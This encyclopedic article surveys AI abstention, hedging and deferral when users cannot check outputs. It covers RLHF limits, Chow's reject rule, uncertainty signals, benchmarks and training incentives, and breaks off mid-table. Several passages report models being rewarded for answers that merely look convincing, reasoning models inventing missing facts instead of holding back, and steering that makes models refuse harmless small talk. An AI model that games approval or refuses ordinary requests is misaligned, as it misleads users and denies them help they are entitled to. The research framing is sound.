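# Abstention and deference when AI outputs cannot be checked

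## What declining, hedging and deferring mean, and when they pay

In machine learning, abstention means withholding a definite answer because it may be wrong or because nobody can check it. The idea dates to work on character recognition in the 1950s, where a machine could reject a letter that it would probably misread. Today it mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text on almost any subject, including many where the person asking can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

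Developers train these models partly on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then adjust the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, traces the method to the practical observation that people can often recognise a good answer to a complex request, even though it is very hard to write down a formula for one. Their approval tracks quality when they can recognise a good answer, but otherwise training rewards the model for whatever else they approve of, perhaps fluency or a confident tone.

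Two other studies suggest that even ordinary approval is less reliable than the method assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped the preferences people had just expressed between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often respond without holding any opinion, especially on questions of value. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Neither study was designed to test answers that are too hard to check. But if people lose track of which of two texts they preferred, there is little reason to expect their approval to be more reliable when they cannot follow the content at all.

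### The fallback and its three responses

A fallback is to use human approval as a training signal only where people can verify the result, and to have the model decline, hedge or defer everywhere else. This makes the model somewhat less useful, but training never rewards it for an answer that merely looked good.

An AI can hold back in three ways. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in her lease is enforceable. The chatbot can decline, replying that it has no reliable answer. It can hedge by giving an answer with a statement of doubt, either in words ("probably not, but courts differ") or as a number ("about 70% likely to be unenforceable"). Or it can defer by passing the question to a person, such as a housing lawyer, instead of settling it. The tenant can act on a hedged answer, but if the chatbot defers, she gets an answer only if the lawyer has one.

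*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the standard survey of the field, defines abstention more broadly. It describes abstention as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with partial abstention in the middle ("I can't answer that, but I suppose..."). It lists five kinds of wording that count: the model says it cannot assist, disputes the question, lays out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge or certainty. Several of those are hedges in the sense just given.

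They also give three grounds for abstaining. The query may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, lacks context or asks for something nobody could know. The model may have too little confidence in its answer. Finally, the query or response may conflict with human values, including safety and privacy. Their formal scheme scores each ground from 0 to 1. The model abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. The system's designer decides how to combine the scores in all other cases.

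On this definition, a chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison and a chatbot that won't guess a stranger's birthday are both abstaining, but for the fallback they need separate names. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because an answer could do harm, whether or not the model could answer correctly. In abstention in the narrower sense, it withholds an answer because the answer may be wrong. A guarantee that the answer was correct would therefore remove the reason for withholding the birthday, but not the poison recipe, which would probably be more dangerous if it were correct.

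The three grounds also do not cover whether the reader could verify the answer. A question can be answerable, the model confident and the request harmless, and the reader may still have no way to tell whether the answer is true.

### Why an answer may be uncheckable

An output is uncheckable when the people relying on it cannot find out whether it is correct with reasonable effort and money, and in time to matter. This can happen in at least five ways, which call for different remedies.

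Sometimes checking an output takes too much work. Suppose a small firm in a dispute with a supplier asks an AI to summarize three thousand emails. Anyone in the office could check the summary by reading the emails, but the firm asked for a summary to avoid reading them.

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to guide the decision. A couple asks whether a fixed or a variable mortgage will be cheaper over ten years. They will know in ten years, long after they have signed.

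The reviewer may also lack the skill to check the work. Someone who reads no Japanese might ask an AI for a condolence letter in Japanese to a colleague's family in Osaka. The translation might be graceful or insulting, and she would have little way to tell which.

Other questions are underspecified, so no reply is right or wrong until someone supplies the missing information. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, and a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same group (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a more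 everyday example, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their mathematical analysis excludes such cases because it defines an error by the question and response alone.

Finally, there may be no agreed answer. Three siblings ask whether their late mother's piano should go to the one who plays, the one with children, or the one who looked after her. They could agree on every fact and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues find that on value judgements like this, annotators' answers are least likely to reflect a settled preference.

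Holding back means different things in these cases. More reviewing hours would solve the problem with the emails but wouldn't help with the mortgage. The AI should answer the phone question with a question of its own, and in the piano case it should perhaps describe the options fairly and say no more. Deferral suits the letter very well, because a Japanese speaker could settle it in two minutes, but handing the mortgage question to a bank clerk only passes the uncertainty to someone else.

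The letter also shows that whether an answer can be checked depends on the answer, the reader, and how much time and money the reader has. The sender's colleague can easily check a translation that the sender can't.

The older technical literature gives different reasons for abstaining, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) reduce to two in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. In ambiguity rejection, the system abstains in regions where it cannot recover the true relation between inputs and outputs, for example because the inputs leave out something that matters. In novelty rejection, it abstains because the case looks too unlike anything in the training data. Both are reasons to think that the system will be wrong, whereas the outputs in the mortgage, email and Japanese letter examples cannot be checked even when they are right.

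### Two separate questions

"The model does not know" and "the human cannot check" are therefore separate conditions, and they can occur in any combination. The table shows what to do in each case under the fallback.

| | People can check the answer | People cannot check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model probably right** | Answer. People confirm it, and their approval is a sound training signal. | Hold back: decline, hedge or defer. The user may lose a correct answer. |
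| **Model probably wrong** | Answer and let people grade it. They catch the error, at the price of the time spent checking. | Hold back. An error here would pass for a good answer. |

The fallback sorts cases by column, according to whether people can check the answer. Most abstention methods sort by row, estimating how likely an answer is to be right and withholding the unlikely ones. The approaches agree when the model is probably wrong and nobody can check, where the case for withholding the answer is easy to make. They also disagree, less seriously, when the model is probably wrong but people can check. A method based on confidence would withhold the answer and save people the work of checking it, whereas the fallback allows a wrong attempt that a person will mark as wrong. In training, such an attempt is even useful, because the low grade is accurate.

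The hard cell is the top right one, where the model is right and nobody can confirm it. The Japanese letter may be flawless, but under a strict fallback the sender doesn't get it, or gets it only with warnings attached. As models improve, this cell should hold a growing share of their best work. The fallback can't easily make an exception for it, because the right-hand column holds the answers the sender can't check, and the right and wrong ones look the same to her. Any rule that releases the good letter and withholds the bad one has to rely on something other than her judgement, and the obvious candidate is the model's own confidence.

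Experiments rarely test the case in that cell. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, tested abstention on 4,326 factual questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The experimenters know the answers even when the model doesn't, so their results apply to the rows of the table only in the "can check" column.

### Chow's rule

For the rows there is an exact answer to the question of when holding back pays. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score from answering is

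p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering is the better choice exactly when p(1 + λ) − λ is greater than 0, which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ).

If λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, and the threshold is 0.75. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the system should withhold it. A guess with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so the system should give it. With λ = 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the 60% guess is worth +0.2, so the system should give that one too. With λ = 9, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the 60% guess is worth −3.

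The rule is named after C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for rejecting a pattern and a general relation between a system's error and rejection rates. He worked with costs instead of rewards. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* paraphrases the rule, the system abstains when its expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes c for the cost of rejecting, so the threshold is 1 − c when the cost of an error is 1. The cost and reward versions give the same threshold. With λ = 3, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 4 points less. Dividing both differences by 4 sets the cost of an error to 1 and gives c = 0.25, so the threshold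 is again 0.75.

A third version appears in recent work on language models, where developers have also built training rewards on the same arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and partial credit t for an abstention. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only with more than a 75% chance of being right, which again corresponds to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but the formula beside it gives 3.)

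When λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Ordinary accuracy scores work this way. Of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues tabulated in 2025, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Somebody still has to choose λ to suit the situation. OpenAI's published guidance, as Kalai and colleagues report it, only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and every positive λ fits that ranking. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Checking also matters, because an error that a person will catch wastes a few minutes, while an error that nobody will catch can lead to further harm. Uncheckable questions therefore tend to require a higher λ, and with it a higher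 threshold.

A higher threshold still lets some outputs through. Suppose the penalty for an error is 3 and the Japanese letter has a 95% chance of being right. Sending it has an expected value of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = +0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it, so under Chow's rule, it should be sent. A strict fallback would withhold it. The two differ because Chow's rule takes the 95% as given, while people adopt a fallback because they suspect nobody can supply that figure.

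The rule also simplifies by fixing the value of abstaining at 0, although when abstaining means handing the question to a person, its value depends on how good that person's answer is likely to be. It also leaves out hedged answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls its division into correct, incorrect and abstain "deliberately simple", and says that tests should ideally also handle replies such as "I would guess...".

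### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule applies to one question at a time. To judge a system over many questions, researchers measure its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers A of N questions and gets E of those wrong, its coverage is A/N and its risk is E/A.

A system can nearly always lower its risk by answering only when it is most confident, but this also lowers its coverage. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a system is useless in practice if it answers nearly everything with poor accuracy, or if it is nearly always right but hardly ever answers.

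This means a single score can mislead. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The figures below apply this example to 10,000 questions, with total scores added for two values of λ.

| | Model answering 5% | Model answering 80% |
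|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Questions withheld | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Total score, λ = 3 | 480 | 4,800 |
| Total score, λ = 9 | 450 | 0 |

The model that answers 80% of questions has the higher accuracy over all questions, at 72% compared with 4.95%. The model that answers 5% has the lower hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, at 0.05% compared with 8%. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model answering 80% scores ten times as high as the other. With a penalty of 9, it scores zero, the same as a model that never answers.

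A buyer can use these figures to choose a model for a given penalty. But they don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the models withhold such different amounts. The model answering 80% might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, but that would have to be tested.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether to withhold each of the 8,000 answers from the model answering 80%. Wrong answers fall from 800 to about 400, and the hallucination rate falls from 8% to about 4%. Risk stays at 10%, because each answer is equally likely to be withheld, whether right or wrong. As Zhang and colleagues note, the apparent improvement comes without any better decisions.

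The remedy is to compare methods at equal coverage. If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, evaluators can vary the threshold for answering and measure the risk at each level of coverage. A model that has learned in training when to abstain usually has only one level of coverage. To compare the two fairly, evaluators adjust the first system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the second, then compare the risks. At equal coverage, a method can have a lower risk only because it produces fewer wrong answers to begin with or because it is better at withholding wrong answers rather than right ones.

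### When nobody can score the answers

The counts of right and wrong answers in that table, and the risks and scores computed from them, depend on an answer key, a set of reference answers used to count the errors. Without the key, coverage is still easy to measure, but risk is not, because E is unknown.

Chow's rule still holds mathematically when nobody can check the answer: answering is the better choice if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The difficulty is knowing p. Even for ordinary classification problems with plenty of labelled examples, Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, observed that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is so hard to achieve that the rule is rarely applicable "as it is". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* relaxes this requirement. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference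 whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a system needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold. But that is still a claim about how often answers of a certain kind are right, and testing it takes the same evidence as estimating p.

A weather forecaster's "75% chance of rain" is sound if it rains on about three quarters of the days that get that forecast. To test a model's 75%, somebody has to collect the answers given at that level of confidence and count how many were right. That would take a lot of work for the three thousand emails, and it would have to wait ten years for the mortgage. In the piano case, there is nothing to count.

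We also can't safely assume that a model's confidence would pass the test if someone could run it. Kalai and colleagues had an answer key and stated the penalty in the prompt. They found that four leading models of late 2025 all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so the models would have done better by abstaining on every question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same at a threshold of 0.75 for all twelve versions of the much smaller open models in his main experiment. Those models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer, so a negative score by itself doesn't show whether they lacked knowledge or chose badly when to answer.

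Moon also tried applying the threshold from outside the model, using a signal obtained by asking a model whether its own answer is correct. The signal became a usable probability only after he adjusted it against labelled questions. He then made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, both made up of short factual questions with known answers. At the 0.75 threshold, this did worse than telling the models they could reply "I abstain". An adjustment that transfers poorly between two kinds of trivia is a poor basis for judging a legal opinion or a ten-year forecast, where there are no labels to show that it has failed.

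Using human approval to score answers without an answer key can favor answering when abstaining would be better. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, but reviewers who cannot follow it approve of answers like it 90% of the time. Answering is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 when scored by approval, but 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 when scored by the truth. Applying Chow's rule correctly to the approval scores would therefore mean giving the answer.

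## How a system can tell which questions to hold back on

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Developers usually get this estimate from the model itself, by asking it, by comparing several of its answers to the same question, or by reading its internal activity. None of these methods shows whether a person could check the answer, so the system needs a separate detector for that.

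### Four signals

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. The system gives the model a question and the model's own answer, then prompts it to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The model outputs a number, such as 80%, or a phrase of doubt. In a variant called P(True), the system prompts the model to judge whether the answer is true or false, then reads the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next word. This probability is available even if the model doesn't output "True", because language models assign a probability to every possible next word. The system can also skip the extra question and use the probabilities of the words in the original answer.

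The second signal is agreement among repeated answers. Models generate their words partly at random, so the system can ask the model the same question ten times and measure how many of the answers match. A model that makes up a stranger's birthday will probably make up a different one next time. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a method that treats variation among the answers as a sign that the model made them up.

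Plain agreement has trouble with wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris, of course" look different but mean the same. Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the answers into groups by meaning. In its simplest form, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A system can sample ten answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and calculate the entropy, H, across the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, H is about 1.49 bits. The system abstains when H is high. This requires running the model several times for every question, and as *Self-Attention as Transport* points out, a high H doesn't show why the model is uncertain.

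The fourth signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer. The probe outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. Running it takes little compute, but developers need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong to train it.

### Why agreement misses confident errors

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each.

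| Question | Ten answers | Largest share agreeing | Semantic entropy | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days are there in a leap year? | 366 every time | 100% | 0 | 366 |
| How long did the Hundred Years' War last? | 100 years every time | 100% | 0 | 116 years |
| When did a certain village library open? | 1911 four times, 1908 three times, 1923 twice, 1897 once | 40% | 1.85 | 1931 |

A threshold on agreement or entropy would flag the library question, but it can't separate the leap year question from the war question, because the two have identical scores. Asking them a hundred times wouldn't help if the model kept giving the same answers.

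Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects each signal. They counted an error as self-consistent when fifteen further samples all matched the model's main answer in meaning. They tested detectors on four open models with science and trivia questions, putting self-consistent and inconsistent errors in separate test sets. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range across models and datasets.

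| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best when errors varied and the worst when they repeated. Probes held up better, though they also lost accuracy, especially when the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other.

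This problem may get relatively worse as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors fell sharply with size, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated errors, which checking for agreement can't catch, will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

A second model can help, because different models tend to make different mistakes. On questions where one Qwen model kept making the same error, a large Llama model kept making that error too only 9.6% of the time. When Tan and colleagues passed each answer to a second model and added a probe on that model's activations, the scores for detecting repeated errors rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. A second model should help less with popular misconceptions, such as one about the length of the Hundred Years' War, because both models may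 have learned them from similar text.

### Questions that have no definite answer

Sometimes the model should hold back because the question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones so that a model can't do well by declining everything. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

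The questions fall into five broad kinds. The benchmark counts six because it separates missing background from unclear intent. The first two columns below follow the benchmark's definitions, and the last adds whether the person asking could normally catch a wrong answer.

| Kind | Why the model should hold back | Could the asker catch a definite wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody has a documented, agreed answer | No |
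| Underspecified | The background or the request lacks a necessary detail | Often, by noticing what the model assumed |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Usually, by looking it up |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | No, since there is no agreed answer |
| Outdated | The facts may have changed since the model's training | Usually, from a current source |

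The benchmark's questions therefore only partly overlap with uncheckable ones. For example, a model with outdated information may not know who holds an office, but anyone can look that up in the news.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and measured how often each held back on the unanswerable questions. Another language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of clinical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters.

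Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they started from. That average covers only two pairs of models, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Allowing one of the models a longer chain of reasoning raised its accuracy, while its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often invented the missing information. Their reasoning also expressed more doubt than their final answers, so it contained some of the signal needed to abstain, but the models failed to act on it.

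A later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding with more models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six open model families. The ordinary versions did better on questions calling for abstention than on answerable ones, though this result came mainly from four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions did worse on the questions calling for abstention. They needed only about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning and often answered anyway.

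Models that plan a robot's actions also tend to go ahead when they should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave such models 6,069 instructions that they should decline, such as fetching a rubber duck when there is none in view. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0%. A model made specifically for robotics abstained on 16.5%, but with a better prompt it reached 93.6%. A prompt gives the models no new information about the scene, so much of the failure may come from what they treat as their job. Because every instruction called for abstention, the 93.6% doesn't show how many sensible instructions the robot would decline with the same prompt. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

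Benchmarks of this type also fix in advance which questions have an answer. *EARS* (2026) cautions that questions made unanswerable by artificial edits may not resemble the ones users ask. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The Japanese condolence letter would count as answerable because a good translation exists, so a model that declined to write it would lose marks.

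### An internal direction for abstaining

If models represent different kinds of unanswerable question in a similar way, a system might need only one internal signal for all of them. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for one in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a prompt, then subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

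direction = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable).

They did this for three question-answering benchmarks, which covered missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. The three directions were related but far from identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The researchers extracted the component the three shared most strongly and added it to the activations while the model wrote its reply.

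This had a large effect even on kinds of question that weren't used to find the direction. On subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions (50 of each), adding the direction raised the abstention rate from 0.00–0.44 to 0.88–0.98, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.08 or less.

But adding the direction also raised abstention on small talk from 0.08–0.14 to 0.64–0.90. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly remark. With the direction added, it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, it said there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra.

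Changing the activations along this direction therefore makes the model withhold more answers in general, but doesn't help it choose which ones to withhold. Lim and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the added abstentions were warranted. A detector would have to read the activations along such a direction without changing them. The small-talk result doesn't rule out such a detector, and Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar directions helped identify unanswerable questions. But the result does mean that a developer who increases abstention by changing the activations should expect to lose good answers too.

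### Undecidable claims without labels

Probes and benchmarks both depend on labels, which people lack when they cannot check answers. Researchers have therefore tried unsupervised elicitation, which aims to extract a model's best judgement of what is true without human labels. One method searches for a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its opposite confident, opposite scores. A related approach is to train on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

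In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised elicitation methods lower their confidence when a claim cannot be settled. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems, which are right or wrong, with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect ones a low score, and political claims a score in between.

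To measure this, they compared how widely the scores spread:

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(equal mixture of both).

The result is 100% if political claims all score in the middle, because the mixture's spread then comes entirely from mathematics, and 50% if both sets have the same distribution of scores. Every method that worked without labels, or with labels only for easy questions, stayed below 60%. If the two sets have the same average score, a result below 60% means the political scores varied more than two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. Some of these methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, with an AUROC above 0.8, but were still not good at recognising claims that had no right or wrong answer.

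Relative confidence can also fall because a method gives claims from the two sources different average scores, as one method did. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different material is unrealistic.

A probe trained with labels did much better. Its training gave every political claim a target halfway between true and false. The labels record only what type of claim each one is, so creating them doesn't require settling political disputes and is far easier than producing an answer key. However, a probe might learn only to recognise political language. Without any labels, developers may not find out that a method has failed until it does serious damage.

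### What a statistical guarantee requires

Conformal methods use labelled questions to turn a rough signal into a guarantee. The standard form outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies related statistics to a system that gives one answer or abstains, and bounds the share of its answers that are wrong.

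Their method starts with a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each question it records the model's uncertainty, such as its semantic entropy, and whether the answer was wrong. It then tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it counts the n answers with low enough uncertainty and the share r of those that are wrong, and calculates a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. One version of that limit is

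r + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n),

where γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. Suppose 1,000 answers pass a threshold fixed in advance and 50 are wrong. With γ at 5%, the limit is 5% plus 3.9%, or 8.9%, so the system can promise an error rate below 10% but not below 5%. If only 100 answers pass and 5 are wrong, the limit is 17.2%. Trying several thresholds requires a smaller γ for each. The method picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the limit below the target.

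In tests on trivia questions with a target error rate of 5%, one Qwen model answered 62% of questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. The weakest model could not meet the target in 99 of 100 random splits of the data, and the method reported the target as unattainable. Confident errors can cause this because semantic entropy cannot go below zero. If more than 5% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold will bring the error rate down to 5%.

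The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It applies to the answers as a group, so a particular answer may be much riskier than average.

Setting a threshold for abstention starts with recording which answers were wrong, and nobody can do that for uncheckable questions. Using a threshold from checkable questions doesn't solve this, because the calibration set includes only questions that someone could label, and these differ systematically from the rest.

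Paying people to check outputs can sometimes restore the guarantee. The firm with three thousand emails could ask for many short summaries, each of a few emails, and have someone check a random sample. The couple choosing a mortgage could use past decades for calibration, but only if they assume that interest rates will behave as they did then.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and in 57% of those in its small virology section. If a system is promised to have a 5% error rate based on such a key, that figure is how often it disagrees with the key, which may differ from how often it is wrong.

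### Detecting that a person cannot check

The condolence letter could score well on all four signals even if the sender can't check it. To detect whether she can, a system needs information about her, such as which languages she reads, how much time she has and whom she could ask.

The crudest detector is a list of subjects on which the system should hold back. The system only has to recognise the subject, so the developer needs no answer key, and users can easily predict when it will hold back. The MMLU audit suggests that some subjects are harder to grade reliably than others, although the virology section is too small to prove much. But a rule against Japanese correspondence would also deny the letter to someone who reads Japanese well. Rules based on other features of the question may work better. For example, the wording of a question about the next ten years shows that the outcome will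 come too late to check the answer against.

A more flexible option is to train a classifier that takes in the question, the answer and a description of the reader, and estimates the chance that the reader would notice an error. Developers could create its training labels by planting mistakes in answers they know to be correct, then recording how many the reviewers find. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 mistakes in summaries of single emails, but only 4 of 20 in summaries of three thousand emails. Their approval is then useful training data for the single-email summaries and nearly useless for the others. The main weakness is that planted mistakes may be easier to spot than those a model makes naturally, especially if training has rewarded the model for sounding convincing.

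Asking people which answers they can check would take less work, but they may not know. In a related experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 83 people judged whether mathematical and common-sense questions had a definite answer. They recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. But noticing that a question lacks a number is probably easier than noticing the limits of one's own checking, because someone who approves a bad answer gets no sign at the time that she missed anything.

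Developers could also show the same answer to several experts and record how much they disagree. If five housing lawyers split three to two over the tenant's clause, approval from any one of them is weak evidence that the answer is right. This method needs no answer key, but it misses misconceptions the experts share, just as agreement among samples misses errors the samples share. Ghafouri and colleagues' work on inconsistent annotators suggests that careless reviewing can also look like real disagreement.

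Expert agreement also shows only what experts can check. Two Japanese speakers might agree that the condolence letter is excellent, so the system would classify it as checkable, but the sender could not have it checked unless the system passed it to one of them.

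## Training a model to decline

A confidence threshold passes or blocks a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model itself to answer "I don't know." To do this, they have to decide how they want it to behave, and the largest companies publish these decisions.

### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and arranged it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to cope with situations their instructions don't cover.

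Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in practice. By his account, the model should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative. He also quotes a warning about any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That warning applies to answers that cannot be checked, because they can win approval just by looking good.

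Guidelines are the lowest-ranked rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz calls them "weak defaults", which the context of a conversation can override without explicit instruction. He writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the spec put "Express uncertainty" at this rank.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Training a model requires deciding how many points to deduct for a wrong answer, and neither style specifies that number.

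A written rule is also only an aim. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

The methods below score a model by comparing its answers with an answer key. They can teach it to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but not to decline when the reader cannot check the answer.

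### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Language models begin to guess during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of existing text, before anyone rewards them for guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof treats the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its misclassification rate, and no classifier can sort statements about facts that follow no pattern and that it has barely seen.

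Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. Later training can break that match and teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers have a reason not to do this.

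The reason is that they compare models on benchmarks, most of which score accuracy alone and so reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found one partial exception, WildBench, which grades replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. By their reading of its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing made-up facts earns 5 or 6.

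Kalai and colleagues showed how this distorts a ranking by giving two OpenAI models the same factual questions twice, once without mentioning the scoring and once telling them to guess because errors carried no penalty.

| | GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
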